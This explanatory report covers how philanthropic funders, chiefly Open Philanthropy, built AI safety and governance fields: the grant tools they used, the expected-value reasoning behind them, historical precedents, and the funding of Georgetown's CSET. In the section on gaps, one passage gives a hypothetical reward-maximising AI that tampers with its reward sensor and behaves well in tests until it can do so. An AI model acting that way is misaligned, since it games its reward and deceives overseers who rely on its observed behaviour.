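# How philanthropic funders built institutions and trained people for AI safety and governance

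## The gaps funders saw and the tools they had

Field creation means funding people, institutions and career paths to turn a subject few people work on into an established field. From 2015, a handful of philanthropic funders, above all Open Philanthropy (which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025), tried to do this for two related subjects, AI safety and AI governance. Very few people worked on either when the funders began. AI safety is research on how to keep AI systems from causing serious harm. Its technical core, alignment, is about getting a system to pursue what its designers intend. AI governance covers the norms, policies, laws, processes and institutions that shape how people develop and use AI.

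### The field in 2015

Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, a brief investigation from 2015, lists five organisations working on these risks. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that did mathematical research, took in about $1.24 million in 2014. The Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford had a budget of about £700,000 in 2013. The other three, at Cambridge, Stanford and in Boston, were too new to have financial figures. The Boston group, the volunteer-run Future of Life Institute, had just received $10 million from Elon Musk to pass on to researchers.

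Money was not obviously the scarce resource. Musk's programme drew about 300 applications for a total of nearly $100 million, roughly ten times what it had to give. Yet a year later Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell who set out Open Philanthropy's case for working on AI, saw few grants that were ready to make. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016), he described his senior staff's time as scarcer than their money. These observations could both be true if many academics would take on a project in the area when someone paid for it, but few had made it their main work and hardly any organisation could put a large sum to use.

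Karnofsky partly blamed incentives in machine learning, which gave the field's leading researchers little reason to think about catastrophic risks. The groups that did think about them had little contact with mainstream machine learning, and most had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members try to work out where money and careers do the most good. Open Philanthropy's staff asked to talk with 35 researchers outside their circle, and 25 did. Most of the 25 had spent little time on the question and were broadly supportive. This sample probably overstates support in the profession, since a few prominent researchers whom the staff expected to be hostile declined to talk.

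The empty field mattered to these funders because they thought AI could become transformative, meaning that it would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Karnofsky introduced the term "transformative AI" in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2016) to avoid committing himself to any particular design. He gave at least a 10% chance of such AI within 20 years.

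### The funders

Open Philanthropy grew out of a partnership between GiveWell and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and her husband Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook. It became an independent organisation in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017). Tuna told Stanford PACS, Stanford's centre on philanthropy, that the couple chose this over hiring staff at their own foundation because they wanted other donors to be able to use the research. Open Philanthropy is now called Coefficient Giving, and it gave the same ambition as the reason for its new name (Coefficient Giving, 2025). AI is one of about a dozen causes it supports, and it is by far the largest funder of AI safety. Funder concentration, the share of a field's or an organisation's money that comes from its largest funder, is therefore high in AI safety.

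The Survival and Flourishing Fund began in 2019 as a way to distribute donations from Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. Part-time recommenders assess the applications. Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), a running digest from an online grants platform, puts the fund's 2025 recommendations at $34.3 million across 88 grants. Moskovitz joined Tallinn as a second funder in 2026.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked at a much smaller scale. It started in 2017 under the Centre for Effective Altruism. By August 2026, when its parent body, EA Funds, announced the fund's closure, it had made more than 820 grants totaling just under $35 million, an average of a little over $40,000 each. Many went to individuals and to projects that did not yet have a bank account. EA Funds has replaced it with a Transformative AI Fund that has full-time staff.

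The FTX Future Fund lasted the shortest time. It opened in 2022 with money from the founders of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX and ended when the exchange collapsed that November. *Longtermist Funders*, an online overview from EA Crux Project, says that other donors have only partly replaced the lost funding.

### Four gaps

A gap is a task that a funder thinks is necessary for AI to go well but that few or no people are doing. Funders with different worries would therefore list different gaps. Open Philanthropy's staff wrote repeatedly about four gaps between 2016 and 2025.

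One gap was a shortage of people able to do alignment research. Karnofsky's example of a problem for them to work on was a system that learns by maximising a reward signal. If it becomes capable enough, such a system may find it easier to tamper with the sensor that reports the reward than to do the task, and it may behave well in every test until it has the means to tamper. Research on problems like this requires serious training in machine learning, and in 2016 few people had that training compared with the number of open questions.

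There was even less research on AI governance, and Luke Muehlhauser, who led Open Philanthropy's governance grants, could not say with confidence which policies a funder should want. Tighter regulation in America and Europe might reduce catastrophic risk, or it might shift development to countries with lower safety standards. In *Our AI Governance Grantmaking So Far* (2020), Muehlhauser called this "sign uncertainty", meaning not knowing whether reaching a goal would do good or harm.

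His arithmetic shows why this matters to a funder. A $1 million grant with a 60% chance of achieving nothing and a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit has an expected value of 0.4 × 100 = 40 units, at a cost of $25,000 a unit. If half of that 60% is really a chance of losing 100 units, the expected value falls to 40 − (0.3 × 100) = 10 units, and the cost rises to $100,000 a unit. A funder in that position has good reason to fund research into which goals are worth having before funding work towards them.

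Governments had few sources of technically informed advice. Karnofsky wanted institutions with policy expertise to analyze different scenarios for transformative AI and publicly advise on whether and when to regulate. He thought regulation in 2016 would probably do harm, and he was willing to fund analysts who would argue against it for the foreseeable future. He also worried that people paid to think about misuse would have an incentive to seek attention, which could lead to premature regulation.

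Funders were slower to recognize the remaining gap, a lack of experts willing to enter public service, though outside advice is of limited use to an agency where nobody can judge it. When Karnofsky wrote of "pipeline building" in 2016, he meant people with deep technical knowledge of machine learning and its risks. By 2020 Muehlhauser was paying for advice on careers in AI policy, and in *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security* (2025), Berger and Oehlsen named government offices among the places they hoped fellowships would lead. Ten years after the work began, they still described a severe shortage of talent, and contrasted AI safety with climate science, which has tens of thousands of researchers.

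### The tools

The funders used general support and hits-based giving in everything they tried. General support is a grant that the recipient may spend on anything within its mission. Karnofsky argued that building a field means backing groups for their leadership and purpose, without demanding an immediate plan for impact. Hits-based giving means accepting that most grants will achieve little in the hope that a few achieve a great deal. Open Philanthropy also spread its grants across differing opinions. Berger and Oehlsen report that many of its grantees disagreed about what the risks were and how to reduce them, and count this as an advantage.

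**A funder can launch an institute inside a university** with a seed grant, which is money to start a new organisation or programme. The university supplies a name, a payroll and a legal home. For example, Open Philanthropy backed a new think tank, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, at Georgetown, a name familiar even to officials who have never heard of AI governance. This tool suits the gap in advice for governments because it gives the institute standing with policymakers and lets experts work full-time on policymakers' questions. The drawback is that the institute must follow the university's rules.

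**Supporting a group that becomes independent.** The funder pays for an existing team of researchers to run its own affairs. The main example is the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), which left the University of Oxford. An independent group controls its hiring, salaries and pace, but must pay for administration that the university used to provide. Independence suited governance research because the right questions were still unsettled and a team needed freedom to change them. Muehlhauser listed GovAI both as a research grant and as a way of finding and training people, so one grant could address two gaps.

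A **fellowship** pays someone for a fixed term to work under a mentor or inside a host organisation. Fellows gain experience and contacts, and can try the work before giving up another career. The host gets a worker it might not have been able to afford. Research fellowships can help address the shortage of alignment researchers, while placements in government offices and think tanks can do the same for the shortage of experts in public service.

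**Scholarships and career advice.** A scholarship pays for time to study, and the funder may wait years to learn whether the student enters the field. Advice costs much less per person and reaches many more people, which makes its effect harder to trace. Muehlhauser singled out the guides, podcast and job listings of 80,000 Hours, a non-profit that advises people on careers with large social effects. Grants for people who want to change profession fall between the two. In September 2026, Coefficient Giving handed its own programme of this kind to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now offers up to $200,000 to someone moving full-time into AI safety or biosecurity. These tools can help fill any gap caused by a lack of people, provided there are jobs for them afterwards.

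**Open calls for new organisations.** EA Funds argues that the field has plenty of ways to train people but far too few ways to start organisations that could employ them. In an open call, a funder invites strangers to propose projects and funds the best ones. Coefficient Giving's *Project Tailwind* (2026) is a call for founders to take on "critical, basic problems that no one owns", on the model of incident investigators in aviation or independent auditors in finance. Grants range from $200,000 for exploring an idea to more than $200 million for an organisation ready to grow. Open calls suit gaps that no existing group wants to fill, but they can also produce duplicate organisations. Coefficient Giving's *Frequently Asked Questions* advises would-be founders to talk first to those already working on the problem and consider joining them.

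### Four levels of success

A funder can judge any of these tools at four levels. The most basic is the money spent. The second is the number of people placed, along with the placement rate (the share of a programme's fellows who obtain a host organisation or a job). The third is the number retained, along with the retention rate (the share of a programme's graduates still working in the field after a stated time). The fourth is the counterfactual effect, which is the difference between what happened with a programme and what would have happened without it.

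Good results at one level do not guarantee good results at the next. For example, two hypothetical fellowships each spend $1 million on 20 people. The first recruits career changers and arranges a host for nearly all of them, but half of those it places return to their old work. The second recruits doctoral students who already publish on AI safety. Fewer of them find a post, and most of those who find one stay, but most would have stayed in the field without the fellowship.

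| | Career changers | Doctoral students |
|---|---|---|
| Money spent | $1 million | $1 million |
| Placed in a host organisation or job | 18 of 20 (90%) | 12 of 20 (60%) |
| Still in the field after three years | 9 of 20 (45%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Of those, would be in the field anyway | 3 | 8 |
| People added to the field | 6 | 2 |
| Cost per person added | about $167,000 | $500,000 |

The first programme does better on placement and added three times as many people, while the second does slightly better on retention. Someone who looked only at retention would close the better programme. Even the last two rows don't account for whether an equally good candidate would have filled a fellow's job anyway, in which case the field has gained less than the table suggests.

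Some levels are also harder to measure than others. Even funding totals differ between sources. Manifund found $324 million of grants for 2025 in the public list of Coefficient Giving's main AI fund, while the funder said it had committed $351 million that year to technical safety, security and field-building. Measuring placements and retention requires a programme to keep track of its former fellows. Measuring the counterfactual effect requires an estimate of what would have happened without the programme, and programmes seldom lead with one. Halcyon Futures, which incubates and funds new organisations, reports 30 organisations launched, $500 million raised in follow-on funding and 200 career transitions supported. These totals do not show how many of those transitions would have happened without its help.

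In 2015, Open Philanthropy's staff wrote that early efforts might be redundant because others might do the most important work once the risks were closer and easier to understand. Karnofsky repeated the worry a year later, saying that AI companies and academics might cover every useful angle on their own. He answered that a field takes a long time to grow, and that having more people think about the risks could prove valuable even if their first projects did not.

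## What funders expected, and the earlier fields they studied

Muehlhauser listed 37 grants that Open Philanthropy made between 2015 and 2020 with AI governance at least partly in mind, 17 of them in 2020. Most went to university groups, think tanks, individual researchers, scholarships and career advice. In those years the funder did little to pay people to argue for AI policies it favored, though a few grants supported a particular goal, such as wider awareness of how hard it is to be confident that an advanced AI system will behave safely.

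### Why harm costs more than failure

A funder that practices hits-based giving accepts many failures. Suppose a $1 million grant has a 95% chance of achieving nothing and a 5% chance of producing 1,000 units of benefit. Its expected value is 50 units, so it is better than a grant of the same size that is certain to produce 40. But if the grant also has a 5% chance of doing 1,000 units of harm, leaving a 90% chance of achieving nothing, its expected value is zero. This is why sign uncertainty, or uncertainty about whether a grant would do good or harm, troubled a funder that otherwise accepted long odds.

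Muehlhauser started with a $1 million grant that has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and no chance of harm, so each expected unit of benefit costs $25,000. In his second case, the grant has the same chance of success, but also a 40% chance of achieving nothing and a 20% chance of doing 100 units of harm. It is still twice as likely to do great good as great harm, but its expected value is (0.4 × 0) + (0.2 × −100) + (0.4 × 100) = 20 units, so each expected unit costs $50,000.

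More generally, if *h* is the chance of harm, the grant is worth 40 − 100*h* units. The cost per unit rises slowly at first and then steeply, from about $33,000 when *h* is 10% to $100,000 when *h* is 30%. At 40%, the grant is worth nothing on average. A funder that required a minimum return per dollar, as Open Philanthropy did, would drop the policy well before *h* reached 40%.

Muehlhauser was as unsure about whether faster AI development would be good as he was about regulation. Faster progress might bring economic growth that makes politics less of a contest over fixed resources, or it might leave less time to build and test safeguards. He faced this kind of uncertainty more often in governance than in technical alignment grants, though he thought it affected those too.

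Waiting can also do harm, which weakens the argument. It may be possible to pass a given policy only for a short time, so a funder who waits for clear evidence will sometimes be too late. And because every probability in the calculation is a guess, a cautious funder can find a reason to avoid nearly any policy.

### Why people looked like a safer purchase

Money spent on a campaign commits the funder to the campaign's goal, whereas a trained person can change course. Suppose one of two opposed policies will do 100 units of good and the other 100 units of harm, and a funder cannot tell which is which. Funding a campaign for either has an expected value of zero. If the funder instead trains an analyst who, a few years later, has a 70% chance of choosing the right policy and gets whichever policy they choose adopted, the expected value is (0.7 × 100) − (0.3 × 100) = 40 units.

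The gain depends entirely on the analyst judging better than the funder can today. If the analyst is right only half the time, the gain disappears. If the training, the employer or the funder biases the analyst towards the wrong policy, the funding does harm. So the case for funding people first depends on the prediction that they will learn something and be free to act on it.

In 2021 Muehlhauser described three bottlenecks that had kept him from spending as much as he wanted. First, very few people shared his main motive, longtermism, the view that protecting the long-run future is a moral priority. He guessed that there were a few thousand in the world, and far fewer had the skills for governance work. Second, nobody knew which policy goals were worth pursuing. He had spent hundreds of hours discussing this with other experienced people, and they did not even agree on whether faster or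 slower AI progress would lower the risk. Third, he found it difficult to break the question of which goals to pursue into research projects for people who were not longtermists.

These problems made each other worse. Better strategy required more research, but suitable researchers were scarce, and Muehlhauser could not easily hand the work to capable people elsewhere. Training more people was an obvious place to start. By the same logic, he advised people entering the field to build experience and credibility over many years, so they could be useful in a later period, perhaps 2 to 15 years long, when governments and companies would make the most important decisions.

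Muehlhauser's account also gives a reason to doubt the bet. He and others had already spent years trying to work out which goals were good, but he saw little improvement and possibly less consensus than before. By 2025, Berger and Oehlsen named specific measures they found valuable, including California's SB 53 and a bipartisan federal bill, both meant to make large AI developers adopt safety and security practices. AI had changed enormously by then, so it is hard to say how much of their confidence came from the people the funder had supported.

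### The nuclear precedent

Muehlhauser opened his 2020 post with the Nunn–Lugar Act of 1991, under which the United States paid to secure and destroy weapons in the former Soviet Union. Foundations had funded the expertise behind the act before anyone knew how governments would use it. Soskis's *Nunn-Lugar Report* (2013) traced this funding to 1983, when the Carnegie Corporation of New York began a programme on avoiding nuclear war between the superpowers. The MacArthur Foundation made seven grants to the Brookings Institution between 1984 and 1989, the last worth $5 million over five years. Brookings and groups at Harvard and Stanford used foundation money to study "cooperative security", in which the two powers would help each other safeguard and reduce their weapons.

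Senator Sam Nunn was in Budapest when plotters in Moscow tried to remove Mikhail Gorbachev in August 1991. He was attending a conference that, as he later told Russia Matters, he believed Carnegie had sponsored. He went on to Moscow to see Gorbachev and came away convinced that Washington had to help the Soviet leadership keep control of its roughly 27,000 nuclear weapons. That autumn he and Representative Les Aspin proposed $1 billion in aid, but they withdrew the proposal in mid-November because Congress was hostile to aiding the Soviets while Americans were short of money.

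Six days later, on 19 November, Carnegie's president, David Hamburg, brought Nunn and Senator Richard Lugar together with Ashton Carter of Harvard, who had directed a six-month study of the Soviet arsenal with Carnegie's support. The study concluded that there was "no option to wait, deliberate or negotiate at length", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Funds Sought to Control Soviet ‘Loose Nukes’*. After briefing the senators, Carter stayed behind with their aides to draft a bill. Two days later he repeated the briefing over breakfast to a bipartisan group of 16 senators. By the end of the month the Senate had voted 86 to 8 for $500 million to help control and destroy Soviet weapons, and President Bush signed the law on 12 December.

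The Congressional Research Service's *Nonproliferation and Threat Reduction Assistance* says the programme grew from $400 million a year to over $1 billion. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) lists 7,616 of about 13,300 warheads as deactivated by the end of May 2013, along with 926 intercontinental missiles destroyed and 498 of their silos eliminated. Muehlhauser described the warheads as dismantled or eliminated, but the agency lists them only as deactivated, and a deactivated warhead may still be intact.

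It is unclear how much credit the foundations deserve for this. In 1995 remarks published by the Clinton White House, Nunn said the Carter report had "an astounding effect". Soskis treated the failed Nunn–Aspin proposal as a rough control, since many of its provisions passed within weeks once senators had heard Carter. But in those weeks Lugar's support had also made the effort bipartisan, the sponsors had dropped most of the humanitarian aid, and four Soviet visitors had come to Washington to ask for help in person. One American expert later said that nothing would have happened without the Russians.

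Soskis's estimate of the counterfactual effect is more modest than is usual. Nunn was already working on the problem and might well have passed a similar law without the report, though almost certainly not as fast. A delay could have mattered a great deal in December 1991, when the Soviet Union was about to dissolve. Soskis's most helpful sources included a dissertation, a National Defense University case study and the recollections of people who took part. Some of those people, including Carter, had done their research with foundation money, which may have influenced their view of how much that money mattered. He also quoted a casebook on foundations that called a straight line from the grants to the law "a gross oversimplification".

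The case still fits the argument for funding people first. In 1983 Carnegie was worried about war between two stable governments, but its grantees proved useful when one of those governments collapsed. They had been meeting Nunn and Lugar at Carnegie events for years. William Perry, the Stanford researcher, later became secretary of defense, and Carter joined him in the Pentagon to run the programme.

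Funders of AI governance had a harder problem, because far more people disputed the dangers of AI than the danger of stray warheads. The law still met opposition from the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, which published an attack calling it wasteful and dangerous. Muehlhauser used the case only to show that governing a technology can prevent a catastrophe on a large scale. He did not suggest that AI risks resemble loose warheads or that AI needed urgent arms control.

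### Fields that foundations helped to build

Nunn–Lugar was a single law, but *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth* (Muehlhauser, 2017) covers whole fields. Muehlhauser read or skimmed more than 50 book-length histories and mainly concluded that funders had already tried most of the obvious methods, such as conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, and that these often worked. In four of his cases, foundations set out to build something.

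| Field | What the money paid for | Main funders | Time to visible results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bioethics | Research institutes, visiting scholars, a journal, university programmes | Several foundations, with federal money | About 15 years |
| Law and economics | Courses for professors and judges, fellowships, law-school centres | The John M. Olin Foundation above all | About 15 years from Olin's first grant |
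| Conservative legal advocacy | Student groups, debates, public-interest law firms | A few conservative foundations | A decade or more, after a failed first attempt |
| Geriatrics | Centres, research posts, training, curricula | The John A. Hartford Foundation | No clear date; grants ran for about 30 years |

Muehlhauser estimated that funders spent only $10–20 million on bioethics from the late 1960s through the 1970s. The Rockefeller Foundation helped start the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation paid for an institute at Georgetown that had 20 full-time scholars within three years. Staff at the Georgetown institute wrote two of the field's most influential texts. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

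Money only partly explains the bioethicists' success. The historian Robert Baker, whose account Muehlhauser found persuasive, argued that the American Medical Association had left ethics to each doctor's conscience, so courts and officials had to look elsewhere for experts when scandals and new technologies arrived. In Europe, where medical societies kept their authority over ethics, bioethicists had little influence. Funders can't create that kind of gap, only have people ready when one appears. In 2015, AI governance seemed to have a similar gap. Muehlhauser also noted that people still debate whether the bioethicists' victory did more good than harm.

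Early donors to the conservative legal movement made an expensive mistake by funding public-interest law firms in different regions of the United States that depended on local businessmen, who gave up free-market principles whenever a subsidy or protective rule suited them. Michael Horowitz made this criticism bluntly in a 1980 report for the Scaife Foundation. He told donors to move the work to Washington, rely less on business, compete for students and stop chasing results that were easy to count. The foundations followed his advice, and by the 1990s they had moved their money from the old firms to groups such as the Federalist Society, a network that conservative law students had founded in the early 1980s, and to a second generation of law firms that won cases at the Supreme Court.

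Steven Teles, the political scientist whose 2008 history Muehlhauser relied on most, drew a lesson from this that suits a hits-based funder: the successful patrons, he thought, had spread their grants widely, learned from the results, and trusted their own judgement of people over formal measurement. Somin (2009), in *Lessons from the Rise of Legal Conservatism*, concluded from the same history that lasting legal change needs trained advocates and judges as well as public demand. One difficulty with Teles's advice is that outsiders cannot easily tell good private judgement from favouritism. Another is that the patrons he studied had a critic willing to tell them that most of what they funded was failing, which other funders may lack.

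Geriatrics had the most patient funder, the Hartford Foundation, which gave up most of its other work in the early 1980s and had made 560 grants worth $451 million by 2012. Its grantees persuaded licensing agencies to add questions about old age to medical exams, which gave schools a reason to teach the subject. Muehlhauser had little doubt that American geriatrics would have grown much more slowly without the foundation, but he found it hard to judge how efficiently it had spent the money.

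### What training did to judges

Law and economics, which applies economic reasoning to legal rules, offers the best test of whether training people is a safe use of funders' money. Scholars at the University of Chicago had developed the approach since the 1940s. Henry Manne, a law professor skilled at fundraising, turned it into a movement through courses, conferences and fellowships. *Linking Law and Economics*, published by the Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association sympathetic to the movement, dates Olin's support to a 1974 grant of $100,000 for Manne's centre in Miami. In the 1980s Olin began paying for programmes at the most prestigious law schools, which put pressure on the others to follow. Olin had spent more than $68 million on law and economics by the time it closed in 2005.

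Manne's fellowship put 33 students with economics training through law school, and 16 of them (48%) found academic posts. Nobody knows how many would have become academics anyway. A later Olin fellowship gave conservatives a year or two at a law school. In 2008 Teles thought it was too early to say whether that fellowship had worked, partly because law schools had, for other reasons, become more willing to hire conservatives.

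The evidence is better for Manne's two-week course for federal judges, which ran from 1976 to 1998. Judges stayed at a beachside hotel with all expenses paid and could bring their families. Business and conservative foundations paid for much of it. By 1990, 40% of federal judges had attended, including appointees of both parties. From the second year the course had more applicants than places, and the organisers accepted judges in the order they applied, so neither they nor the donors could choose those who seemed likely to be persuaded.

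In *Ideas Have Consequences*, Ash, Chen and Naidu (2024) used this to estimate the course's effects. They compared each judge's decisions before and after the course with those of other judges on the same court in the same year. Courts assign cases more or less at random, so judges who had taken the course heard a similar mix of cases to those who had not. The data covered appeals court opinions from 1970 to 2005 and a million criminal sentences. After the course, judges used more economic language in their opinions. They also voted against regulatory agencies more often, particularly in labour and environmental cases, and became more likely to send defendants to prison.

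Two weeks of teaching apparently changed how judges, who are some of the most independent officials in the United States, used their power. The study's design is imperfect because judges chose when to apply, and some later took advanced courses that may account for part of the effect. It is still much stronger evidence than a history of a successful movement, because it estimates what the same people would have done without the training.

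That is encouraging for anyone who wants to influence policy through people, but it counts against the idea that this approach avoids uncertainty about whether the effect will be good or bad. The course will look like a success to someone who thinks American courts were too friendly to regulators, but like a lasting harm to someone who thinks prison sentences were already too long, since appeals court rulings bind later judges. The organisers invited liberal economists as well as conservative ones, but a regular instructor recalled that Manne gave the liberals safe topics such as supply and demand. A fellowship in AI policy could tilt its graduates' views in the same way without anyone telling them what to think. Alignment training carries a different risk, because the skills it teaches are also useful for building more powerful systems.

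Law and economics also drifted from the direction Olin had set. Teles observed that as the field became respectable, moderate liberals came to outnumber the free-market scholars the foundation had preferred. The economist Robert Litan complained in Fortune (2008) that the subject had become too mathematical and hard to understand, and had lost momentum and funding after Olin closed. A funder unsure of its own goals may welcome some drift of this kind, since it suggests that scholars are following their own judgement. It also means that the funder cannot count on the people it supports to pursue whatever goals it eventually settles on.

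### The missing failures

Muehlhauser chose cases that seemed similar to AI risk as it stood in 2016 and that had good sources. He drew many candidates from collections of philanthropic success stories. Relying on good sources and success stories favours fields that grew, because people write more about movements that succeeded than about fields that faded despite a foundation's support.

The distortion can be large. If 20 foundations tried to build a field with the same methods and five succeeded, historians might write up all five successes and one of the 15 failures. A careful reader of those histories would see five successes in six attempts, or 83%, when the true rate is 25%. Muehlhauser's finding that the usual methods "often work" is therefore weak evidence of a new funder's odds. The histories can show that a method has worked at least once, how the people involved thought it worked,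 and roughly how long it took.

Muehlhauser looked at two fields that stayed small. Cryonics is the freezing of people after death in the hope that future medicine can revive them, and molecular nanotechnology is a proposal for tiny machines that build things atom by atom. Advocates of both courted the public before doing much technical work, and spoke dismissively of scientists in neighbouring fields. Those scientists responded by shutting them out. Cryobiologists, for example, changed a professional society's rules to keep cryonicists from joining, according to a cryonicist's history. This was an uncomfortable parallel for advocates of work on AI risk in 2016, who also had few ties to mainstream machine learning. But Muehlhauser was very unsure that the quarrels had mattered much, since both fields may have stayed small simply because their central claims were doubtful.

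Some fields have grown without a guiding foundation. American environmentalism expanded quickly in the 1960s and 1970s. Foundations gave early money to many of its organisations, but most of the energy came from members and small donors. One of the movement's most useful laws requires federal agencies to study the environmental effects of major projects. It came from a senator who had almost no help from environmental groups, and the groups realised only later that they could sue under it. Cases like this make it harder to assume that when a field grows after a foundation arrives, the foundation caused the growth.

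A field can also owe its success more to wealthy backers than to its strategy. Muehlhauser thought this was true of neoliberalism, the free-market movement that began with a meeting of 26 thinkers in 1938 and took about 40 years to reach power. Its ideas were good for large companies and rich people, who paid to spread them, and he doubted that the same strategy would work for a cause without such backers. AI safety has some wealthy donors, but Berger and Oehlsen reported in 2025 that it also faced new, well-financed opposition as AI became more important to the economy.

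The earlier fields were also a poor match for AI because they took so long to develop. Bioethics needed about 15 years to reach most medical schools, and law and economics needed about as long to reach a large share of judges, even though both had older scholarship to draw on. Open Philanthropy started in 2015 and thought there was at least a 10% chance of transformative AI by 2036. If a fellowship begun in 2020 took as long to show results as Manne's programme did, the results would come in about 2035.

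## Case history: a new think tank at Georgetown

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) produced visible results much faster than bioethics or law and economics had. Open Philanthropy launched it at Georgetown University in January 2019 with $55 million over five years. By March 2021 its founding director was leaving for a job at the White House. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking machines to China, a subject CSET had studied since its first year. It is hard to tell how much of this the grant caused.

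### The bet on Jason Matheny

Open Philanthropy's *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology* gives the funder's reasons. Its staff expected growing demands for government action if AI research kept moving quickly. The effects of that action would depend on details nobody could foresee in 2019, so the staff wanted officials to have good advice when the time came. They called the lack of such advice one of the most important gaps they knew of.

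Open Philanthropy's staff also agreed with Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the Navy, who had argued in a report called *Technology Roulette* that national security officials confused technological superiority with safety. A country can be ahead of its rivals and still suffer from accidents, or from what he called emergent effects, such as the First World War, which no single part of a system would produce alone. The staff feared that a race for the best AI could end in a similar way, for instance if each side believed it had to strike first or lose its chance. They had already funded outreach about Danzig's report.

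Much of the case for the grant rested on Jason Matheny, who had run IARPA, the research organisation of the US intelligence agencies, and sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created in 2018. The staff checked his reputation in private conversations with leaders in defence, intelligence and policy. They also noted that he had worked for years in global health and seemed to share their interest in doing as much good as possible with a given sum.

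Most of the team he had recruited had worked in government. Dewey Murdick, who led data science, had worked at IARPA and the Department of Homeland Security. William Hannas had been the CIA's main analyst of published Chinese science and technology. Ben Buchanan, who taught at Georgetown, had written a book on cybersecurity and statecraft. Helen Toner, the director of strategy, had worked at Open Philanthropy itself before studying China's AI industry in Beijing.

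CSET planned to track technology in countries that mattered to American policymakers, write reports and briefings with practical options, and prepare its staff and students for government posts. Open Philanthropy recorded four risks:

- Advice on advanced AI might be premature, because its effects were still speculative and poorly understood.
- By drawing attention to AI and security, CSET might bring on regulation too early and do harm.
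- Matheny might leave, in which case the funder "would need to reconsider" its support.
- CSET would face the troubles of any new organisation, many of which nobody would anticipate.

The staff still thought the grant "an excellent bet" for a funder that practised hits-based giving.

### Adding up the grants

Open Philanthropy went on to make at least three more grants to CSET.

| Award | Amount | Purpose |
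|---|---|---|
| January 2019 | $55 million over five years | To launch the centre |
| January 2021 | $8 million | General support |
| August 2021 | $38.92 million over three years | General support |
| After August 2021 | $3.33 million over three years | A study of biological research that could be misused |
| Total | $105.25 million | |

Open Philanthropy intended its January 2021 funding to add to its original support, particularly for work on AI and security. Good Ventures' *Center for Security and Emerging Technology — General Support (August 2021)* uses almost the same wording to describe the much larger grant that followed. The funding for biology came from Open Philanthropy's separate programme on pandemics and biosecurity.

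CSET announced a funding increase of $42 million and a total of more than $100 million for 2019 to 2025. No single grant matches the $42 million, but the August grant and the biology grant add up to $42.25 million, so CSET was probably counting both. The total is right with or without the biology grant, since the three AI grants alone add up to $101.92 million.

The four grants average about $15 million a year over seven years, or twelve times what the Machine Intelligence Research Institute took in during 2014. Other donors gave far less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, a grant record from November 2019, lists $2 million over two years for work on AI and cybersecurity. In a report on its first five years, CSET (2023) grouped its donors by how much they gave, and the ranges imply that Open Philanthropy had provided between 82% and 96% of the money.

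Nearly all of this was general support. Murdick valued that because researchers could choose the most important topics without having to deliver short projects on a donor's timetable. It also gave Open Philanthropy little control over the topics.

### The director leaves

Matheny stayed for a little over two years. On 8 March 2021, CSET announced that he was joining the Biden administration (Nextgov, *Biden's Latest Tech Appointments*, 2021). According to FedScoop, he took three technology and national security posts, split between the National Security Council and the White House science office, and Murdick became CSET's interim director.

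This was the event that Open Philanthropy had said would make it reconsider. Five months later it made the August grant, which paid about $13 million a year, compared with $11 million under the founding grant. It did not explain in its August notice how it had weighed the change of leader. It had described Matheny's career in the January notice but named nobody in the August one.

Murdick, by then the permanent director, told The Hoya, Georgetown's student newspaper, that the original money had been "basically a risk", and called the new grant "validation funding" for a model that was working. He had an obvious interest in saying so, but the funder had also had more than two years to watch him and his colleagues work.

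Matheny's departure was a mild version of the danger. He left on good terms for a job in which he could use what CSET had learned, and preparing people for such jobs was one of the centre's goals. If he had quit after six months, or fallen out with Georgetown, Open Philanthropy would have faced a much harder decision. CSET was able to keep going without its founder once he had hired a team, but it may have needed him to get started. Jordan Schneider, who hosts a podcast on China and technology, argued in ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025) that the centre exists only because the funders trusted Matheny enough to take up a subject they had been ignoring.

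### What CSET produced

Within three years CSET had published over 120 reports and had more than 50 full-time staff, compared with 20 scholars at Georgetown's earlier bioethics institute. By the end of 2023 it had 63 full-time staff and had published more than 250 reports. It had also translated 510 documents, mostly from Chinese, and put 192 of them online. Its researchers gave over 300 briefings that year and testified eight times. CSET's *2024 Annual Report* (2025) counts more than 80 pieces of analysis and hundreds of briefings for 2024.

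All these figures measure activity. Citations are slightly better evidence that somebody found the work useful. By the time of the 2021 announcement, CSET could point to citations in reports from the White House, the Senate Foreign Relations Committee and the Congressional Research Service. It also listed the National Security Commission on AI, but Matheny had sat on that commission while running CSET, so the commission's citations are weaker evidence of what outsiders thought.

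The best evidence of CSET's influence concerns small things. The White House's 2023 plan for AI research referred directly to work by CSET's Ali Crawford on prize competitions. Toner told ChinaTalk about an agency that could not decide whether to write "generative AI", "large language model" or "foundation model" in an influential policy document, and later said that a CSET explainer had settled the matter.

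The evidence of CSET's influence is weaker for bigger decisions. In a February 2023 report, CSET researchers Emily Weinstein and Ngor Luong identified more than 160 American investors in Chinese AI companies. President Biden later signed an order restricting such investment, and CSET wrote that the order "reflected some of the same policies" as the report. But officials could have reached those policies by themselves. Toner says her colleagues worked closely with the administration on whether it had the data to enforce such rules, which makes some influence on the details more likely.

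By the time of the 2021 announcement, former CSET staff had moved to the National Security Council, the White House science office and Congress, though the announcement did not include a count. A former researcher also co-founded a fellowship programme. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports, based on government records, that Matheny brought Buchanan into the White House under a law that lets agencies borrow experts from universities and non-profits. Georgetown kept paying Buchanan's salary and benefits, and the government reimbursed the university each month. Critics later objected to such arrangements.

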